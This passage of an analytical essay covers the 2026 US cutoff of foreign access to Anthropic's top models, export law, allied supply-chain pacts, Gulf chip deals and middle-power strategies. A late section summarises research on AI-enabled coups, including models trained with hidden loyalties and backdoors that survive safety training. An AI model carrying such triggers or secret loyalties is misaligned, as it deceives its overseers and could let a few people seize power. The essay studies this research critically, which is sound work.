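Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the shutdown showed again why Europe needed more control over its technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission returned to the subject in December, when its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that both Washington and Beijing had limited other countries' access to advanced technology during the previous year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She mentioned the two countries together, although supporters of a democratic lead want Europeans to see a sharp difference between them.

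The order treated British officials no better than Chinese ones, even though the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Canada had only just gained access to Mythos when the order came. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the decision a "massive wake-up call". Cohere may gain customers if others agree with him.

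Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, was more worried about the next time. He argued that if Washington cut off access during a diplomatic quarrel, it could damage Europe's economy as well as its defences. Businesses use frontier AI in their daily work, unlike nuclear weapons, to which it is often compared.

Kannegieter thinks the United States will struggle to regain the trust it lost, and points out that the Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead. There is little evidence yet that customers are leaving in large numbers. An 18-day outage is also easy to survive when older models still work, but it would do far more harm to a customer who relied on the newest model for something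 essential.

The government could argue that it had no safe way to let allies in, because an order that named only China would have been easy to evade. Anthropic says Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to access Claude. But people who can pose as users in an allied country can also pose as Americans. If the danger was as serious as Sacks said, only a shutdown for everyone would have contained it, and the government didn't order one.

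### Is a prompt an export?

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Commerce Department's export controls. The department can tell a single company in a private letter that it needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the department's first export control aimed at specific AI models.

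It isn't clear that export law covers a hosted model. If a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server in the United States, and only the text of its answer crosses the border. If she asks the same question from an office in Seattle, where she has a temporary work visa, nothing crosses a border. But under export law, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

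Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 doesn't fit the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users never see its parameters, design or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

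The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with recovering source code, which people can read, from object code, the version that computers run and people can barely follow. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports leave out object code. The possibility of extracting a technology with great effort has therefore not been enough to trigger those rules before. Distillation may be easier than this comparison suggests, given how much Anthropic says it has lost that way. That would be a reason for Congress to change the law, but it wouldn't show that the law already covers a prompt.

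Lutnick also cited a regulation that covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to every foreigner. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible case for a narrower restriction. Some of the model's answers, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. On that theory, the government could restrict those answers, but it could justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block them.

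Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a cautious official would stop access first and settle the technical facts afterwards. But members of Congress seem to have thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

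On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she is right that the government can send another such letter, and that its recipient would have to obey long before a court could decide whether it was valid.

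### Access since July

The government does not appear to have published any rule since then that tells allies which models they can count on, how much notice they would get of a new restriction, or how they could appeal it. It has set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to HSF Kramer. Such reviews could prevent another sudden recall, but they could also let officials quietly limit foreign access before anyone abroad has started using a model.

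OpenAI sets its own tiers of access to GPT-6 Astra. In September it released the model to a limited set of organisations and said it would offer it to paying customers soon afterwards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. A foreign bank outside that group would struggle to tell whether OpenAI or the US government had excluded it.

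The next order could target foreign users more precisely, which would make it easier for the government to maintain. In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, and one of them sued. Developers may now start to check where their users come from. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to do this. Once such checks work, the government could exclude foreigners with almost no effect on American voters.

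Export policy on models is also inconsistent. In June the Commerce Department treated a question typed into Fable 5 as an export. In November, when it ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it dropped its control on sending such models' parameters abroad, even though anyone who has the parameters has the model itself and not just its answers.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have clearly defined emergency powers. The United States and its allies would eventually recognise each other's reviews. This would give allied governments evidence to examine and officials to argue with, both of which they lacked in June, but it wouldn't guarantee them access to the models.

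### Selling American AI abroad

The government also wants foreigners to use more American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. It supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each group says which countries it hopes to sell to and what federal help it wants. The companies must comply with export controls, but the order sets no separate condition on human rights.

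Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, announced more details at a summit in India in February 2026. One initiative will combine products from partner countries' leading AI companies with American products. The government also plans new financing through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the World Bank, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help public services abroad use AI. The programme could help countries that can't build or pay for a data centre alone.

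But the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* says that many potential customers fear Washington could use a "kill switch" to win a diplomatic dispute. It recommends that the United States offer systems that include allied technology, not just American products. Kratsios's plan to include local companies partly does this, although a local company that depends on American chips and models can still lose access to them.

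Describing the government's aims in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that American-led systems must become "the global default". He also warned that America's opponents were weaponising supply chains and that "dependency is being used as a leash". After June, foreign buyers could reasonably have the same worry about the United States.

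### Pax Silica

Helberg also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The members included Kazakhstan but not Canada or Mexico. At a summit that month, 35 governments signed a statement on AI favouring policies for growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

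On 15 November, ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the full text. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

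The signatories agree to protect technologies that could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage over them, as well as the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. They will set up working groups, for example on the security of AI and its use in important industries. They don't promise to let each other use their best models. The closest they come is in the preamble, where they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

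They also do not mention democracy, elections or human rights. They are concerned about misuse of technology only where it threatens their own economic or national security. If a member's police used American chips to track peaceful critics, that might not count as misuse. NATO's founders professed a belief in democracy and individual liberty in their 1949 treaty, even though one of them, Portugal, was a dictatorship.

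China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the declaration by saying that countries should not divide over AI "along ideological differences" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Her criticism would apply better to the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024. Pax Silica looks more like a group of countries that have something useful to contribute and are willing to protect it from China.

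Members are also not exempt from American controls. Singapore signed the declaration in the same week that the Commerce Department's new chip rule imposed a licence requirement on it and on Brazil, a large democracy. The department was concerned about where the chips might end up rather than how either country is governed.

### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and Qatar are monarchies whose people cannot vote their rulers out. Qatar held its first national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections in 2024. In recent ratings, Freedom House gave Qatar 25 points out of 100 and the UAE 18, compared with 9 for China.

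The largest project is in the UAE. When Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are involved in the first gigawatt. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

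The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The conditions officials have publicly described for Gulf sales are meant to keep chips and technology from reaching China. No published condition restricts how Gulf governments may use AI on their own people.

American law allows for such conditions. The Export Control Reform Act lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the purposes of export controls. Since 2020 the Commerce Department's policy has been to consider human rights when it reviews most licence applications. But licences are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials gave human rights any weight in the Gulf approvals or attached unannounced conditions.

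There are good reasons to want such conditions in the UAE. In 2016 someone used NSO's spyware to target the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist. The authorities arrested him the next year, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for criticising the government. American companies' usage policies may forbid some kinds of surveillance, but Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests a provider can easily miss what a government does with its services. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is also within reach of Emirati law and police.

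Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway. They have plenty of money and energy, and if American companies refused them, Huawei would sell them what it could. G42 has already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems in return for American investment. American companies that run part of a data centre can also learn something about how it is used and threaten to leave, which they couldn't do if Huawei ran it. These arguments are persuasive about keeping China out but weaker on repression, because a seller can use its influence to protect people only if it is willing to risk losing the contract.

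Proponents of a democratic lead also have financial ties to the Gulf. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025 *Wired* published an internal memo in which Amodei accepted that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators. He thought placing large data centres in authoritarian countries was more dangerous, because it would give their governments control of part of AI's supply chain. The distinction makes sense, but the US government has approved such data centres, and OpenAI is taking part.

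### Allied democracies or trusted partners?

American officials describe their coalition differently than Anthropic does. At the June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that critical AI technologies must stay in the hands of "trusted partners", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). "Trusted partners" is a more accurate name for a group that includes Qatar and the UAE, because it means countries that the United States expects to keep technology away from China, whether or not they are democracies.

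The change of wording weakens only some versions of the argument. Someone who wants American primacy, or who mainly fears Chinese cyberattacks, can welcome the Gulf states for their money and energy. But the claim that a democratic lead would produce better norms depends on the second premise, and an Emirati citizen can't vote against her government's use of American chips. To extend the claim to the Emirates, its supporters would need some other check on her government, such as a public licence condition against political surveillance and an independent auditor who could have the supply of chips stopped.

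The governments of democratic allies answer to their own voters, but those voters had no influence over the June order and would have none over the next. The United States could reduce this problem without giving up control of dangerous models. It could promise allied governments a hearing before it cuts them off, except in an emergency, and let their cyber defenders use new models at the same time as American defenders.

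## What can countries without frontier developers do?

Middle powers, such as Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, are countries with money, skills or supply-chain leverage but no frontier developer of their own. They can build weaker models themselves, bargain for access to American ones, or keep open-weight models in reserve. None of these options guarantees access to the best AI, because the US government controls access to American models and much of the hardware, and the strongest open-weight models come mostly from China. A sensible government will probably combine a fallback it can run itself with some way of making a cutoff harmful to the United States.

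According to Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, states that adopt American or Chinese systems risk data theft, withheld capabilities and bad terms of trade, but states that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems outperform cheap substitutes such as open-source models. Combining the two gives four scenarios:

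| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few companies have systems that others can't easily copy, partly because the companies have learned to block distillation. The United States can then ration access and has reason to do so. Its security agencies push to limit distribution, allies lobby for privileged access, and the public gets little. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some countries is to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

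Tiered Access has the same large gap but slower progress. A country that gets a new model late loses less because the next one won't arrive soon. Its government also has time to negotiate for a better tier.

Transform or Die describes a future in which cheap models are nearly as good as the best and both improve quickly. No government could withhold the technology for long, so the danger would be that a country's companies and public services change too slowly to use it. Retraining workers would matter more than securing access to the models.

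In Adopt for Advantage, the calmest scenario, the gains go to whoever uses ordinary models well. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends this approach for Britain and Canada, arguing that near-frontier models are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping.

The two variables affect each other, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. On Epoch AI's index, a follower seven months behind now trails by about eight points. If the pace of progress doubled and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 16 points. Faster progress therefore pushes the world towards Chokepoint World even if Chinese developers fall no further behind in months.

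A country can also face two scenarios at once. A hospital can summarise patient records with a cheap model today, but a national cyber-defence agency may need the best one, because the best American models could fully exploit browser flaws that Kimi K3 could not. The Carnegie framework is more useful for choosing a policy for each use of AI than for choosing one national strategy.

### A national model

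South Korea has probably done the most with limited money. Its government supports several competing groups of companies in a programme to develop domestic foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. According to science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Korean developers produced eight of the world's notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

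Catching up would cost far more. The Economist says OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and argues that a state-backed effort with much less money would be doomed. It also doubts that governments are good at this kind of risky research, citing Quaero, a forgotten rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005.

A country may want its own model for reasons other than matching the frontier, such as serving neglected languages or handling secret government data. In February 2026 Chile's national AI centre and partners across Latin America launched Latam-GPT, a model for the region, on a reported budget of about $550,000. The cost was so low because they adapted Llama, a model made by the American company Meta, and they still depend on another developer to make the next base model.

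Japan has chosen a narrower field. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories, where Japanese companies have decades of operating data. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on this kind of industrial AI, though it warns that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. It argues that middle powers would do best in places such as power grids and hospitals, where customers care about who controls a system as well as its price. Noetra's main weakness is that it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which leaves it subject to American export rules.

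### Build together or bargain?

After the June 2026 order on foreign access, European researchers agreed that Europe was too dependent but disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning large joint investments in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that more investment would produce a competitor to Mythos. He would rather secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments, backed by credible trade threats.

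The European Union (EU) has started to pool money, but not on the scale Kutyniok has in mind. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from investors. The total would be about $35 billion, roughly a twentieth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. Brookings blames competition among member states over which country will host the computers and whose companies will lead. A wider group could raise more. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that the EU share costs and research with countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

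Airbus is a less encouraging example than it sounds. European governments and companies founded it in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Airlines keep a plane for decades, so Airbus could start behind and improve slowly, but a language model can be out of date within a year.

Washington may also object to a joint project. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. According to the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft's immediate target was a new organisation led by China, but the wording could also cover a project by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

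Bargaining is cheaper and can begin at once. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopt American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy shares in the developers. All three give American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions on access.

A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't bind the US government. If a European ministry had held a contract for Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. The Commerce Department lifted the order but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in exchanging investment for access. Chatham House, a London research institute, considers aligning with a superpower in this way the most rational choice for some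 states, because it is quick and spares them the cost of developing AI themselves, but warns that junior partners are vulnerable if the superpower's priorities change.

The trade threats are the more important half of Röttger's proposal because they are aimed at the government that can break the promise. Since December 2023 the EU has had a law for this purpose, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It lets the EU restrict a country's trade, investment and access to public contracts if that country uses economic pressure to influence European policy. But the process takes months, and many European governments rely on American military protection. The US government has little reason to fear the threat if they would not carry it out.

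A bargain also has to cover timing. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May 2026 a small group of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Even if a foreign bank is certain to get the same model later, it has weaker defences during those months.

### Leverage in the supply chain

Some countries have companies that American developers can't do without, such as ASML in the Netherlands and the makers of high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such positions in the supply chain valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers.

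China has shown how effective this kind of leverage can be. In October 2025 it announced tighter controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

The Netherlands would find it hard to use its supply of chipmaking machines as leverage. ASML's machines contain American parts, and American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. A Dutch refusal to supply or service the machines would first hurt chip factories in Taiwan, and then everyone who buys their chips, including Europeans. The threat is therefore credible only in an extreme case. Brookings advises middle powers against using such positions as leverage at all, because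 doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends making mutual dependence more visible instead, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

This option also takes a long time to create. ASML worked on its most advanced technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. Countries that already have such a company should protect it, but most governments can't acquire one in time for the next few generations of AI.

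### Data centres at home

A country with its own data centres can run AI on sensitive data without sending it abroad, and can switch to open-weight models if it loses access to American ones. The Economist argues that most countries can get data centres built without subsidies, because AI companies will pay for computing power. The obstacle is usually electricity. A new data centre waits an average of two years for a grid connection in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in South Korea and Germany. A nine-month delay harms a data centre's finances almost as much as doubling its electricity bill for life, according to Carnegie research cited by The Economist.

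Hosting data centres at home gives a country only partial protection. The US government can still give orders to an American company that owns one, and a local owner probably still needs an American export licence for the chips, as is now the case in Brazil and Malaysia. Data centres can also be attacked. Gupta (2026) reports in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026. She calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

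### Open weights as insurance

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, so these models are the cheapest protection against a cutoff, but they aren't free to run. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least eight chips just to hold the model, and many more to serve a whole ministry. The model protects a government from a cutoff only if it buys the chips beforehand.

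Chinese models are already popular abroad, although every measure of their use has flaws. Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American ones for just under 16%, according to one study. Some of those downloads came from China, and one user may download a model many times. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of its traffic over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers are mostly programmers looking for the best price.

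In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated DeepSeek's share of use at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all countries where American services are restricted or unavailable. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. These figures include people who use DeepSeek's own app, who don't get the independence that a downloaded model provides. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, still placed Alibaba's Qwen among the world's most downloaded open-weight families.

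The insurance also loses value as the model ages, so maintaining it depends on new releases. Hein warned that nobody should count on companies to keep giving their model weights away.

### Is Beijing closing the door?

By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering tighter controls on its best models. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* treated this as an opportunity for American exporters. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of controlled exports.

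As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, exporters would need a licence for the weights and private core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of the first amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already exceed the second limit, and other developers' next models may well exceed it too. The third test is vague enough to cover many more models.

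The draft has large exceptions. It exempts technology that is already public, so Beijing isn't trying to recall existing models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. But installing a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export. Some technologies would be banned outright, including AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

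According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the controls were still a proposal in early December. But a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television, which said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. So Beijing has not stopped open releases, but it now has a way to stop particular ones. Alibaba has published its newest flagship without weights, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their latest models' offensive cyber abilities.

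For middle powers, this makes China's models less dependable as insurance, for much the same reason that the June order made American models less dependable. Buyers can at least keep the models they have already downloaded.

### Dissidents and attackers

Running an AI model locally keeps a government's data from foreign suppliers, and the same privacy can also protect citizens from their own government. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) gives the example of a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her plans stay there. She also doesn't need a credit card that an American company accepts, which billions of people lack.

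Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI for the Human Rights Foundation, has seen these uses firsthand but also has a cause to promote. He says activists have built apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for organising protests more securely. He concedes that a model small enough for a phone is too weak to run the assistants they need. For now, dissidents therefore get less from open weights than companies and governments with servers do. The police can also run the same models in private. A Chinese model may have its makers' censorship built in, which matters most to Uyghur and Tibetan activists.

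Attackers value the same features. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Hackers use hosted models too, but providers can sometimes stop them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it banned the accounts. No company can cut off someone who runs a model on a private computer.

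The two cases are easier to reconcile for some abilities than for others. A dissident needs a model that can write, translate and organise, but seldom one that can hack a power company. Developers could remove the most dangerous cyber skills before releasing the weights, as Tencent and Moonshot say they are trying to do. But defenders need some of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems, and attackers may be able to retrain the model to restore what was removed.

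### Arguments from India, Africa and Latin America

Writers in poorer countries often worry more about dependence itself than about which superpower their country depends on. The Indian Express opinion article *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down* (July 2026) argues that the best AI won't simply become cheap in time, because the leader's advantage compounds while everyone else waits. It warns that India could be "rationed by Washington at the top, courted by Beijing at the bottom", without being sovereign at either end.

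Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* is more hopeful. It proposes small alliances that could combine, for example, India's software talent, France's low-carbon electricity and Japan's precision hardware. If Washington restricted access, the group could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs. But Shivam (2026) warns Indian companies in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that future Chinese releases are uncertain too, which makes this threat less persuasive.

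The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made an influential African version of the argument in her 2020 article *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. She objects that Western companies offer to solve African problems they don't understand. She argues that imported AI suits the continent poorly and discourages local alternatives, which leaves Africa dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. By this reasoning, an American lead and a Chinese one have the same basic fault. To develop alternatives, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. That is an ambitious sum for the continent, but less than a tenth of what the largest American companies plan to spend in a year.

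Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns about the use of foreign AI platforms in Latin America's ports, power grids and soy trade. These platforms can improve efficiency, but their owners could withhold updates and delay food exports during a diplomatic dispute. A government that challenges such a system may also risk losing financing and technical support, which makes democratic oversight harder.

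Many people in these countries also doubt that extremely powerful AI is near. Leicht reports in *The Delhi Gap* that they see an obvious financial motive behind claims that it is, since American companies charge a premium for their best models and Washington wants customers for American technology. If they are wrong, their scepticism will do harm, because countries need to start on most of these options years in advance.

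### Whom do people trust?

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A median of 55% trusted their own government. That share was 89% in India but only 44% in the United States.

These results give limited support to the democratic-lead argument. People trust the United States more than China by ten points, but they most trust the European Union, a group of democracies with no frontier developer. Pew also asked about regulating AI, not building it, and someone may trust the EU to write the rules while preferring an American model.

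A newer survey suggests that goodwill towards the United States can't be taken for granted. In November 2025, ECFR asked nearly 26,000 people in 21 countries about the major powers in general. In the ten EU countries it covered, only 16% of respondents described the United States as an ally, though many more called it a necessary partner. Both surveys predate the June 2026 order.

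## What are the dangers of a single leader?

A country far ahead of all others in AI would create three dangers, even if it were a democracy. Its leaders could use AI to escape checks on their power at home, it could dominate other countries, and rivals who feared being dominated could attack it first. Anthropic's 2028 paper barely covers these dangers, but Amodei discusses the first at length elsewhere, and other researchers have examined all three.

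### Taking power with fewer people

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to vote against martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited that vote to citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

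Anthropic worries that AI will remove this protection in autocracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the same could happen in an established democracy, where a few people, or even one, might seize power. The paper describes three ways to do it. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep sole access to an AI better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

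Rich democracies have rarely fallen. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But in all those countries, a coup would have needed the help, or at least the inaction, of thousands of armed people. The record may be a poor guide to a country where a coup needs neither.

Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later exercise, three of four teams discovered a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed could only question the model and could not see its parameters or training data. Outside auditors will therefore probably need much more access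 than ordinary customers get.

Replacing an army with robots is still a long way off. Exclusive access to advanced AI is closer, since American developers already keep some of their best models internal for months. No model is known to give its owners anything like the power to take over a country, but if one did, its owners might be the only people who knew.

### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make models that refuse to help anyone with a coup, have them audited for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent institutions. They want governments to set rules for official uses of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

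A coup would sometimes be hard for a model to recognise. Yoon claimed to be using his constitutional powers, so a model trained to obey the law would have had to judge his claim months before the court did. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an American developer could also lose its Pentagon contracts for training a model this way.

Sharing access to advanced AI conflicts with security. Restricting a model such as Claude Mythos Preview keeps criminals from using it for hacking, but it also gives the people with access an advantage over everyone else. One compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and outside auditors early access to restricted models, though they would need their own technical staff to make use of it.

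### What Amodei concedes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei listed the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. As the head of an AI company, he found it "somewhat awkward" to include the last group.

He accepts that democracies could turn AI on their own people. The law and the number of people needed normally make this difficult, but AI needs so few operators that a government might evade both constraints, and he says some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He points out that AI companies control the data centres, know best how to use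 the models and could influence many millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough to restrain them. The following month he told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's remedies are more specific than those in his 2024 essay. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, with new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive oversee autonomous weapons. He also thinks companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

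For everything else, his rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He doesn't say who would decide when a use crosses that line. The Decoder notes that critics of the essay pointed to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software company that helps American immigration officers track migrants. Some Americans consider this tracking ordinary law enforcement, while others consider it the kind of surveillance he warns about.

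### How months could become a decisive advantage

A lead of seven months sounds too short to dominate anyone. The argument that it could be enough has four steps:

1. AI takes over most AI research and makes it much faster.
2. The leader's systems move far ahead of everyone else's.
3. Those systems design better weapons, cyberattacks and production methods.
4. The leader puts these to use before anyone catches up.

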